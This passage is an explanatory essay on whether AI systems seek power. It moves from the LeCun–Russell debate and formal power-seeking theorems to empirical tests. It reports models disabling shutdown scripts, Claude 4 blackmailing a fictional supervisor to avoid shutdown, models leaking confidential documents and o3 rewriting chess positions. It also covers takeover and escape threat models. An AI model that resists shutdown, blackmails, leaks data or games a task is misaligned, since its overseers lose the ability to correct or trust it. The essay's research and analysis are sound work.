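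By the end, LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that objectives must be easy to update because nobody can predict all their consequences. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could change. LeCun thought this risk was low but gave no estimate, and Russell never said how likely it was that a machine with sensible safeguards would still go wrong. Russell wanted to avoid the question by giving up fixed objectives.

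LeCun also dismissed much of the discussion as premature, since nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. That was reasonable in 2019, but it is much less so now that companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

### Turner's criticism of both sides

Alex Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about power-seeking when the debate took place, later wrote that both sides had been confused. He thought they should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or the one that training produces, given a particular environment and a range of objectives an agent might have. Russell had described one objective for which disabling the human was best, and LeCun had replied that designers could choose others, but neither said how common each kind of objective was.

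Turner thought LeCun and Zador made some good points in their article, such as asking why an objective that people choose must reward power-seeking. But he objected that a survival instinct could have sources other than evolution.

Turner has since also criticised his early work for treating a reward as if it specified a machine's goal. He now thinks of reward as something that shapes what a system learns during training. A robot rewarded for each coffee might, like the coin-collecting agent, end up pursuing something else. If he is right, Russell's calculation describes a machine that already pursues coffee above all else, and whether training would produce such a machine is a separate question.

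### A better answer than LeCun gave

*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay posted a month after the debate, gives LeCun a stronger defence. It distinguishes two machines that the coffee example tends to conflate. One is a simple coffee trolley that can only follow its programming and might at worst scald someone's ankle. The other is a general-purpose servant that has never fetched coffee before and has to work out what the request means. It must realise whose coffee to bring and how much, and that it should not freeze the coffee to avoid spills or download a photograph of a cup instead.

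A machine that gets all of this right would presumably also know that the person asking does not want anybody to die for the coffee. So it may be hard to build a generally intelligent machine that has no safeguards, even if nobody adds them deliberately. This is a better argument than calling designers stupid, because it does not require them to think of every safeguard in advance.

One commenter replied that the servant's real goal would be to satisfy requests, and that it could understand a request for coffee perfectly and still pursue that goal in a terrible way. It might breed creatures that constantly make easy requests. Understanding what people want doesn't mean being motivated to do it. The essay still makes Russell's dangerous robot seem less ordinary, because the robot has to be both very good at interpreting people and indifferent to most of what it learns about them.

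### A robot that is unsure of its goal

*Fetch The Coffee!* adds that a general-purpose servant would probably be unsure what the person wanted. Russell had already seen a use for such uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, analyses a robot that tries to do what a human wants but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

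Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is worth +10, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Switching itself off is worth 0. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch working.

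The robot defers because it treats the human's decision as information. The coffee robot has no reason to do that, because it is certain that only coffee matters. It treats a person reaching for the switch as just a hazard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the decision is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

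The main limit of this result is that the robot's willingness to defer depends on how sure it is and how much it trusts the human's judgment. The table below extends the example to more confident robots and to a human who chooses wrongly one time in 20.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
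| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The robot that is 99 per cent sure does better by ignoring the fallible human. In this example, waiting is better only when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is completely certain will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Ignoring people is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would ignore adults in the same way.

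Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too hesitant to be useful. The paper finds that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, use them to find out what the human wants, and then decide for itself.

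The off-switch game gives some support to LeCun's view that designers can avoid the problem, but it supports a different kind of design from his. The planner in objective-driven AI takes its objective as given, so it has no uncertainty about that objective that would make it defer to a human. Its designers would have to protect the off switch with an explicit guardrail. Designers of a robot like the one in the game would still have to build or train it to pursue what the human wants.

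### From power-seeking to catastrophe

A machine that guards its off switch might be only a nuisance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the further steps that would make it a catastrophe. He argued from six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

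1. People will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that can plan, understand what power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
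4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth in total. **(People who rely on the no-drive claim deny this premise.)**
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The no-drive claim does not strictly contradict any of the six premises. According to premise 4, power-seeking results from faulty objectives, and an objective can be faulty without containing any desire for power. To reject premise 4, LeCun also needs his claim that designers can choose good objectives and guardrails, which also conflicts with premise 3.

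Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5 per cent in 2021, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He called the original estimate highly unstable. A reader who thinks designers will manage the risk well could accept his reasoning and arrive at a much lower figure.

Carlsmith considers the objection that only evolution makes creatures seek power, and cites Zador and LeCun for it. He replies that some versions of the objection miss the argument, which does not infer that AI will seek power from the fact that humans do. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers could train AI not to seek power without much difficulty, since, unlike evolution, they would be doing so deliberately.

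He also responds to the observation that many clever people show little interest in power. Most people do not try to start a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. On this view, Einstein's lack of political ambition is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could get power easily.

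But not every faulty objective leads to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI that is supposed to send electricity to two towns but, during certain storms, sends it to only one. This could do serious harm, but the system is not trying to gain control of anything. It would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

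In a later essay, Carlsmith admitted that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. An AI may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to, much as an employee who could use more money may decide not to hack the company's payment system. The employee might have scruples, fear getting caught or be happy enough with the job. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may also have no time to steal extra computing power and use it.

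These considerations are much weaker if an AI can take over easily and in many different ways. Trying would then carry little risk, and the AI could probably find a method that its scruples allowed. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could be in that position, especially if AI advances very quickly. But he thinks people may well be able to prevent it, partly because other AI systems could help improve security and monitor the most powerful one. LeCun had made a similar suggestion in 2019, when he proposed a machine built to neutralise a rogue AI. Carlsmith adds that the guard systems might also seek power, either separately or together with the AI they are supposed to restrain.

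## What the theory of power-seeking proves

Russell's coffee robot shows that one particular goal would give a machine a reason to protect its off switch. Turner wanted to find out how many of a machine's possible goals would do the same. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most objectives make it best for the agent to avoid shutdown. The paper cites Zador and LeCun's article for the view that people worry about power-seeking because they imagine machines as human, but the proof needs no assumption about instincts or emotions. How much it tells us about real AI depends on what "most objectives" means and how closely real systems resemble the agents in the proof.

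### A machine with three places to end up

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell described in the debate. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. An action takes the agent from one state to the next, and chance sometimes affects which state that is. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward over time.

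In about the smallest case where the argument works, a machine can either shut down, which puts it in a state called Off, or stay on and then choose between two other states, A and B. It remains forever in whichever of the three states it reaches. The machine maximizes its average reward in the long run, so only the end state matters.

Suppose someone draws the rewards for Off, A and B independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties practically never happen. Each state then has the same chance of getting the highest reward. The table lists the six possible orders, with 3 for the highest reward and 1 for the lowest.

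| Off | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six possible rankings of A, B and Off, or two thirds of them. The machine stays on because it cannot reach A or B once it is off, even though it places no value on being on. If it could choose among n end states besides Off, staying on would be best in n cases out of n + 1, so with 99 such states it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

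### Swapping the rewards

Turner and colleagues compare versions of the same reward function, so they do not need to assume that rewards are drawn at random. In the top row of the table, Off has the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of Off and A, or of Off and B, produces a version in which staying on is best. The same is true of the second row, and the four versions produced this way are all different. So whatever the actual numbers are, two versions favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

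The same argument works in much larger environments if they have the right symmetry. The agent's options after one action must contain a copy of its options after another, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set of options into part of the larger one.

"Most reward functions" therefore has an unusual meaning. It refers to a count of all the versions of any given reward function made by reassigning its numbers to the states. At least as many versions favor the action that keeps more options open as favor the alternative, and under slightly stronger conditions, sometimes more do. The count gives every version equal weight, however unlikely anyone is to build a machine with it.

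Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

They also give a way to measure power. It is based on the best result an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a machine stuck in Off can expect 50. A machine that can still choose between A and B gets the higher of two random numbers, which is about 67 on average. The general formula is

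Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate, γ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the agent values a reward that comes one step later. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

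Gaining power in this sense is not always the best choice. Suppose one path leads slowly to three end states, and another leads quickly to two of the same three. The slow path gives more power because it can reach all three, but it is the better choice only if the state the fast path can't reach is the best, which happens one time in three. Turner and colleagues include an example with these odds to show that their main result is not true simply by definition.

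### What the theorem leaves out

The proof covers agents that can see everything relevant, live in an environment with a finite number of states and follow an exactly optimal policy. The main result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state. With random rewards, it is as likely to prefer Off as the state immediately after staying on, so it has no general bias against shutdown.

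The most important omission is the designer. A designer who wanted the machine to accept shutdown could choose one of the top two rows in the table above, however many other rows there were. This is LeCun's point that people choose an AI's objective. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

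In the small case, if Off always had the highest reward, the machine would switch itself off at once and be useless. The designer therefore has to make Off the best state only when somebody asks the machine to stop, which may give the machine a reason to influence whether anybody asks.

The theorem also leaves out other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

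### Systems that learn

No real AI system is perfectly optimal, so Turner looked for a weaker condition. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that decision-making procedures tend to seek power if they are retargetable. Roughly, this means that somebody can redirect them towards different outcomes by changing their goal or some other setting, as a driver redirects a satnav by typing in a new address. The result applies even to an agent that thinks of a few plans at random and picks the best.

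DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) then asked, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, what happens once training has shaped an agent's goal. They considered every goal that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. For the coin-collecting agent, these include reaching the coin and reaching the place where the coin always lay. They assumed that the agent learns one of these goals at random and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

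Rewards for states that the agent never visited don't affect its behaviour in training, so the swapping argument still applies to those states. An agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but if it stays on, it can return to a rewarding state repeatedly. Krakovna and Kramar prove that if the agent can revisit n new states often enough, at least n out of n + 1 of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. For example, if someone moves a robot to an unfamiliar building with nine rooms that it can revisit any number of times, at least nine-tenths of those goals would make it resist being switched off there.

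This is closer to how developers build AI, but it depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training, and being shut down must also be new to it. If the developers had regularly switched the robot off during training, the theorem would not apply.

The assumption that the agent learns a goal at random is also hard to accept, because it means the rewards in the new building are unrelated to anything the robot has learned. Training usually affects how a system behaves in new places, so a robot that has stopped on request in a hundred kitchens will probably stop in the next one. A system can carry over the wrong lesson, as the coin-collecting agent did, but its behavior in a new place still depends on what it learned.

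Turner now regrets treating reward as if it were a machine's goal in his early work. He has also come to agree with a critic who told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic argued that people with brains optimal for reproducing would probably be born knowing a huge amount, which doesn't help predict what real people do.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk (existential risk) are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He still worries about people who turn models into agents and give them such tasks, and about misuse by governments.

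Turner's doubts about optimal policies are more reassuring about language models than about the machines LeCun wants to build. A trained language model does not necessarily search for ways to achieve an objective. LeCun's planner does, because it looks for the actions that minimize its objective function. The better it gets at this, the more closely it resembles the agents in Turner's theorem.

### Useful, pursued and pursued at any price

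An AI system might not try to get power even if power would help it achieve its goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people often confuse three claims of very different strength.

| Thorstad's name for the claim | Applied to money | Applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Money would help most people with their plans | Power would help AI systems with many different goals |
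| Goal Pursuit | Most people try to earn some | Many AI systems would try to gain some power |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Most people would do anything to control all the money in the world | Many AI systems would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own |

Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. In this he is like Carlsmith's employee who decides not to hack the payment system. Safety researchers need the claim in the bottom row to predict a catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that neither Turner's theorem nor the usual informal arguments establish it.

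The informal argument starts from the claim that AI systems will probably have faulty goals. Thorstad agrees that many will, but a faulty goal need not be dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would threaten nobody. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything. He points out that the best-known examples of faulty goals come from very simple systems, such as an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see and put a bucket over its head.

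He expects more capable systems to make fewer mistakes of this kind because they understand what people mean. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an appalling plan, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent with access to a laboratory would do.

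Thorstad has three objections to Turner's theorem. One is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs a reason to expect machines to seek control over humanity. A machine could avoid shutdown without taking over the world, for instance by hiding a spare copy of itself.

He also describes an environment called Dreamland, where the designers replace the single Off state with a large network of harmless states. Once inside, the machine can do nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If A and B are the only end states outside Dreamland and there are 98 inside, a machine with random rewards will enter Dreamland 98 times in 100. Designers could then solve the shutdown problem just by adding enough harmless end states.

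A defender of the theorem would presumably reply that an intelligent machine would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply. But the original argument relied on counting states, and if 98 similar states should count as roughly one, we can't infer much about what a machine will do from the number of states. This is a serious objection to using figures such as "99 times in 100" as forecasts. It does not affect Russell's coffee robot, whose one known goal gives it a reason to stay on however many end states there are.

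Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing made the swapped values very unlikely, so it isn't luck that he is law-abiding. If blackmail and murder were also options, many more rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime.

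How reassuring this is depends on how well training shapes what a system wants. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. People who think alignment is difficult disagree, and Turner's theorem cannot settle the dispute because its model does not include training.

### What random desires would favour

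In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow concedes more to the safety researchers than Thorstad does. He assumes that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, gets her desires at random, and asks what she would probably do. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue.

Gallow proves that if Sia has only two options and no later choices, she is equally likely to prefer either option, whatever the options are. The two-thirds figure in the shutdown case arises only because staying on leads to another choice.

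With more options, or with choices that follow one another, he finds that random desires favour some kinds of action:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia can choose between two certain outcomes and a gamble spread over a great many outcomes. The value of the gamble is an average of many random numbers, so it will be close to the middle. It is the best option only if both certain outcomes are worse than the middle, which happens about a quarter of the time. She picks each certain outcome about three-eighths of the time.
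- **Keeping her present desires.** Suppose that Sia will be able to choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but that changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. She will usually do better by keeping her desires, because she can then take whichever prize she now prefers.
- **Having more choices later.** If Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for many days, she will probably wait. Today's prize is unlikely to be the best of them all.

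Gallow does not find a general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires who sticks to her plans, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans begins with the safe option and the rest begin with roulette, so she will probably pull the trigger. Keeping more choices open is therefore different from trying to stay alive. Killing all humans might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since people create many of the decisions an agent faces.

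He concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false". The tendency to keep present desires is the most worrying one for LeCun's plan to correct misbehaving machines by changing their objectives. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that finding in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without protecting its goals from change.

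### Where power does and does not help prediction

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea, in response to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He considers an agent with unknown goals that makes a series of choices leading to a final outcome, whereas Turner's agent receives an endless stream of rewards. At each point the agent has access to certain lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

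"Wider" can mean several things, and Tarsney proves a different result for each.

| What the more powerful position offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it than not |
| Better prospects in every direction, as extra money might provide | Almost certainly chooses it |
| As much as the other position or more, after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
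| Better prospects in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose it than not |

The top row covers survival, with a little idealisation. A living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. The row about extra money also implies that if a position offers better prospects in every direction, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will run at least a small risk to reach it.

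These results are more general than Turner's, but they rarely apply neatly to real choices, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably do.

His proof uses two kinds of power that are hard to compare. In an example with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with 1/6. An agent that is easy to please regards three outcomes as perfect (worth 1) and one as terrible (worth 0). An agent that is hard to please regards only one as perfect and the other three as terrible.

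| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value for an agent that is easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Expected value for an agent that is hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad result, while the other wants a better chance of the one good result. Predicting which position an agent will prefer requires knowing something about its goals.

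This problem disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better, whatever the agent wants. Real agents never have such power, but something close to it would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to how an AI will behave when it has a good chance of near-absolute power than when it is in a world like ours. Even the most powerful people today have rivals, and seeking power is risky and means giving up things they might value, such as a quiet private life.

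Tarsney's argument leaves some important gaps. An agent might have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, and so might refrain even when power would be useful. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney notes, however, that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

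The difference between near-absolute and ordinary power matters for LeCun's case because he expects a world with many AI systems, in which good ones keep bad ones in check. If he is right, agents will rarely have the chance to gain near-absolute power, and instrumental convergence will be of little use in predicting what they do. Safety researchers who expect one system to become far more powerful than all the others have much more reason to rely on it. We cannot use the theory to predict which of these worlds we will get.

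### What each side can take from the theory

Turner and Tarsney show that ordinary goals and the structure of a situation can give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. Safety researchers can therefore fairly say that they are not just imagining machines as human, and LeCun cannot rule out power-seeking by pointing out that machines did not evolve.

But "most" in Turner's theorem is a count of rearranged rewards, not an estimate of what developers will build. Forecasting how most AI systems will behave requires evidence about the goals that training produces and what the systems would be willing to do for them. Safety researchers who go from "most goals" to "most AI systems" without that evidence are claiming more than Turner and his colleagues did.

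LeCun can fairly reply that if people can reliably give a machine an objective that makes it accept shutdown through good design, it does not matter how many other objectives would have made it resist. But the theorem does not help show that people can do this. With an open-weight model, everyone who retrains it would also be choosing its objective.

LeCun also can't simply adopt Thorstad's reassuring argument, because it relies partly on the moral understanding that language models acquire from human writing, and LeCun distrusts models that imitate people. Gallow thinks that people who want to understand the danger should spend less time theorizing and more time finding out what AI systems want, if they want anything.

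## Whether today's models seek power in tests and in use

Gallow's advice to find out what AI systems want is easier to follow now than in 2019, when LeCun and Russell could argue only about hypothetical robots. Researchers have since run thousands of tests in which a language model could resist shutdown, take resources it had no right to, or deceive the people in charge. Some models have done all of these things. The dispute about drives depends on why they did, which is much harder to establish.

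### Five explanations for the same act

Suppose a model is halfway through a list of maths problems when it learns that a program is about to switch it off, and it disables the program. There are at least five possible explanations for this behaviour.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A final goal of survival or power | The model values staying on for its own sake | It resists even with no task left and clear orders to stop |
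| A means to the task | The model has to stay on to finish the problems | It resists only while staying on helps |
| Imitation of human writing | The model acts as people, or machines in stories, act when someone threatens them | Its behaviour changes with the role or the plot |
| An unclear instruction | The model thinks that finishing the problems matters more than allowing the shutdown | Clearer wording stops it |
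| Reward hacking | Training has rewarded the model for getting marks by routes nobody intended | It goes after the score even when that defeats the purpose of the task |

The explanations can overlap. An unclear instruction, for example, may leave a model free to treat staying on as a means to its task.

None of the five would strictly refute the no-drive claim, because even a model that valued power for its own sake might have got that goal from its training rather than its intelligence. But such a model would refute LeCun's prediction that AI systems will not want power. A model that sought power only as a means to another goal would not refute that prediction, but it would support Russell's warning.

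### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Palisade gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

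When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell sharply for two of them, to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Even when Palisade added that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted 2 per cent of the time.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions did not make clear which one the models should follow. To test this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of a similar set-up.

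| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown until the warning appears | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The researchers counted any hesitation as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the 7 per cent in the top row looks worse than it is. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the bottom three conditions.

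Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and the team did not claim its wording would work in every setting. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well, even in DeepMind's version of the test. Still, a model with a strong survival drive should have resisted when told it was about to be wiped and replaced, and none did. Gemini may not have treated the threat as real, since its written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

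The bottom row is directly relevant to the coffee robot, which LeCun said in 2019 would lose interest in preserving itself once it had delivered the coffee. The models did accept shutdown once they had handed in their answers. But when they still had problems to solve, and no clear order of priority between finishing them and allowing shutdown, they often resisted shutdown, as Russell said the robot would.

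Google DeepMind concluded that the test showed a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and was poor evidence that models pursue aims of their own. One reader objected that the models had worked out that shutdown would interfere with their task, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. Nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. Another commenter answered that a model may protect itself because shutdown would interrupt its current task, without having a general habit of self-preservation. The results fit that description well, and this limited kind of self-protection is enough for Russell's argument.

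Thorstad also urges caution because the models were not doing anything harmful when the shutdown came, the study used only one task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He is right that the study is far from showing that an AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But it is only partly reassuring that clear instructions solve the problem, because people often give unclear ones.

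### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic put models under heavier pressure in a 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*. In its most famous scenario, Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails and infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

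The study also tested possible causes separately. All sixteen models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when given a goal that conflicted with the company's. According to LawAI, a think tank on AI law, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4 per cent of runs and GPT-4o in 6 per cent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99 or 100 per cent. Some models still resorted to blackmail when their goal did not conflict with the company's and the only pressure was the threat of replacement. This looks more like a wish to survive than anything in the maths test.

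In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that staged tests like this show much about how models tend to behave. They point out that Anthropic's scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal, which Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material. With an office affair, a deadline and a single way out, the scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, and language models are very good at continuing plots. The researchers compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is no reason to think he would be violent off stage.

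The title refers to psychologists who believed in the 1970s that they had taught apes to use language. One of them, Herbert Terrace, recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", such as relying on anecdotes and not using control conditions. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived them by posing as a blind person, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

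They also object that frightening cover stories can make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better may waver between the two. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down faces a similar conflict, but people read its wavering as a threat to humanity.

Summerfield and colleagues do accept that o3 often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 did so in 8 per cent. They add that the same study also counted some unexpected moves as hacking, although a model might simply have played badly.

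These criticisms weaken the blackmail study more than DeepMind's, which had the kind of control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues recommend. Even if the criticisms are right, a model that acts out a thriller while connected to a real company's email could do as much harm as one that wanted to survive.

### Drives learned from people

Models could acquire human drives by imitating what people write, a route that Zador and LeCun's evolutionary argument leaves out. Summerfield and colleagues themselves give a good reason to expect this. Much of what people write describes schemes to deceive others, gain resources or win power, and safety training may suppress only part of what models learn from it.

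Imitation is a natural explanation for a bias that *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca, 2026) found in most of the 23 models it tested. Each model had to decide whether a company should replace one AI system with another, and judged the same case both as the system facing replacement and as its proposed successor. A fair judge would reach the same verdict both times, but most models let their role override the merits of the case more than 40 per cent of the time. They invented switching costs as the existing system and dismissed those costs as the successor.

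People often favour themselves when someone proposes to replace them, and the models showed a similar bias. It was weaker when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same model, and stronger when they described the two as competitors. It persisted even when keeping the old system created an explicit security risk. The models had no unfinished task that gave them an obvious reason to favour themselves, so this is some of the better evidence for a learned attachment to survival. But the models only gave verdicts, and they may have been arguing for their assigned side, as a barrister does. The test did not measure what they would do if they could stop the replacement.

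Researchers in California tested whether models would protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a friendly history. A later Fortune article (2026) reports that the researchers suggested models may have picked up people's instinct to protect loved ones, and even strangers, from human data.

Saving another model doesn't help a model survive, so this result is stronger evidence of imitation than of a survival drive. One of the researchers, Dawn Song, told Fortune that their prompts had not stressed the importance of completing the task. This matters because a Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts left out such language, which companies rarely use.

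### Tests that resemble ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid dramatic storylines and unclear instructions. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, such as keeping a service within its budget or submitting an analysis before a machine shut down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget job, for instance, the model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

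Every model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). The table gives the rates for seven of the conditions.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 1.4% |
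| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps with the job | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it does not help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure is blocked | 17.6% |

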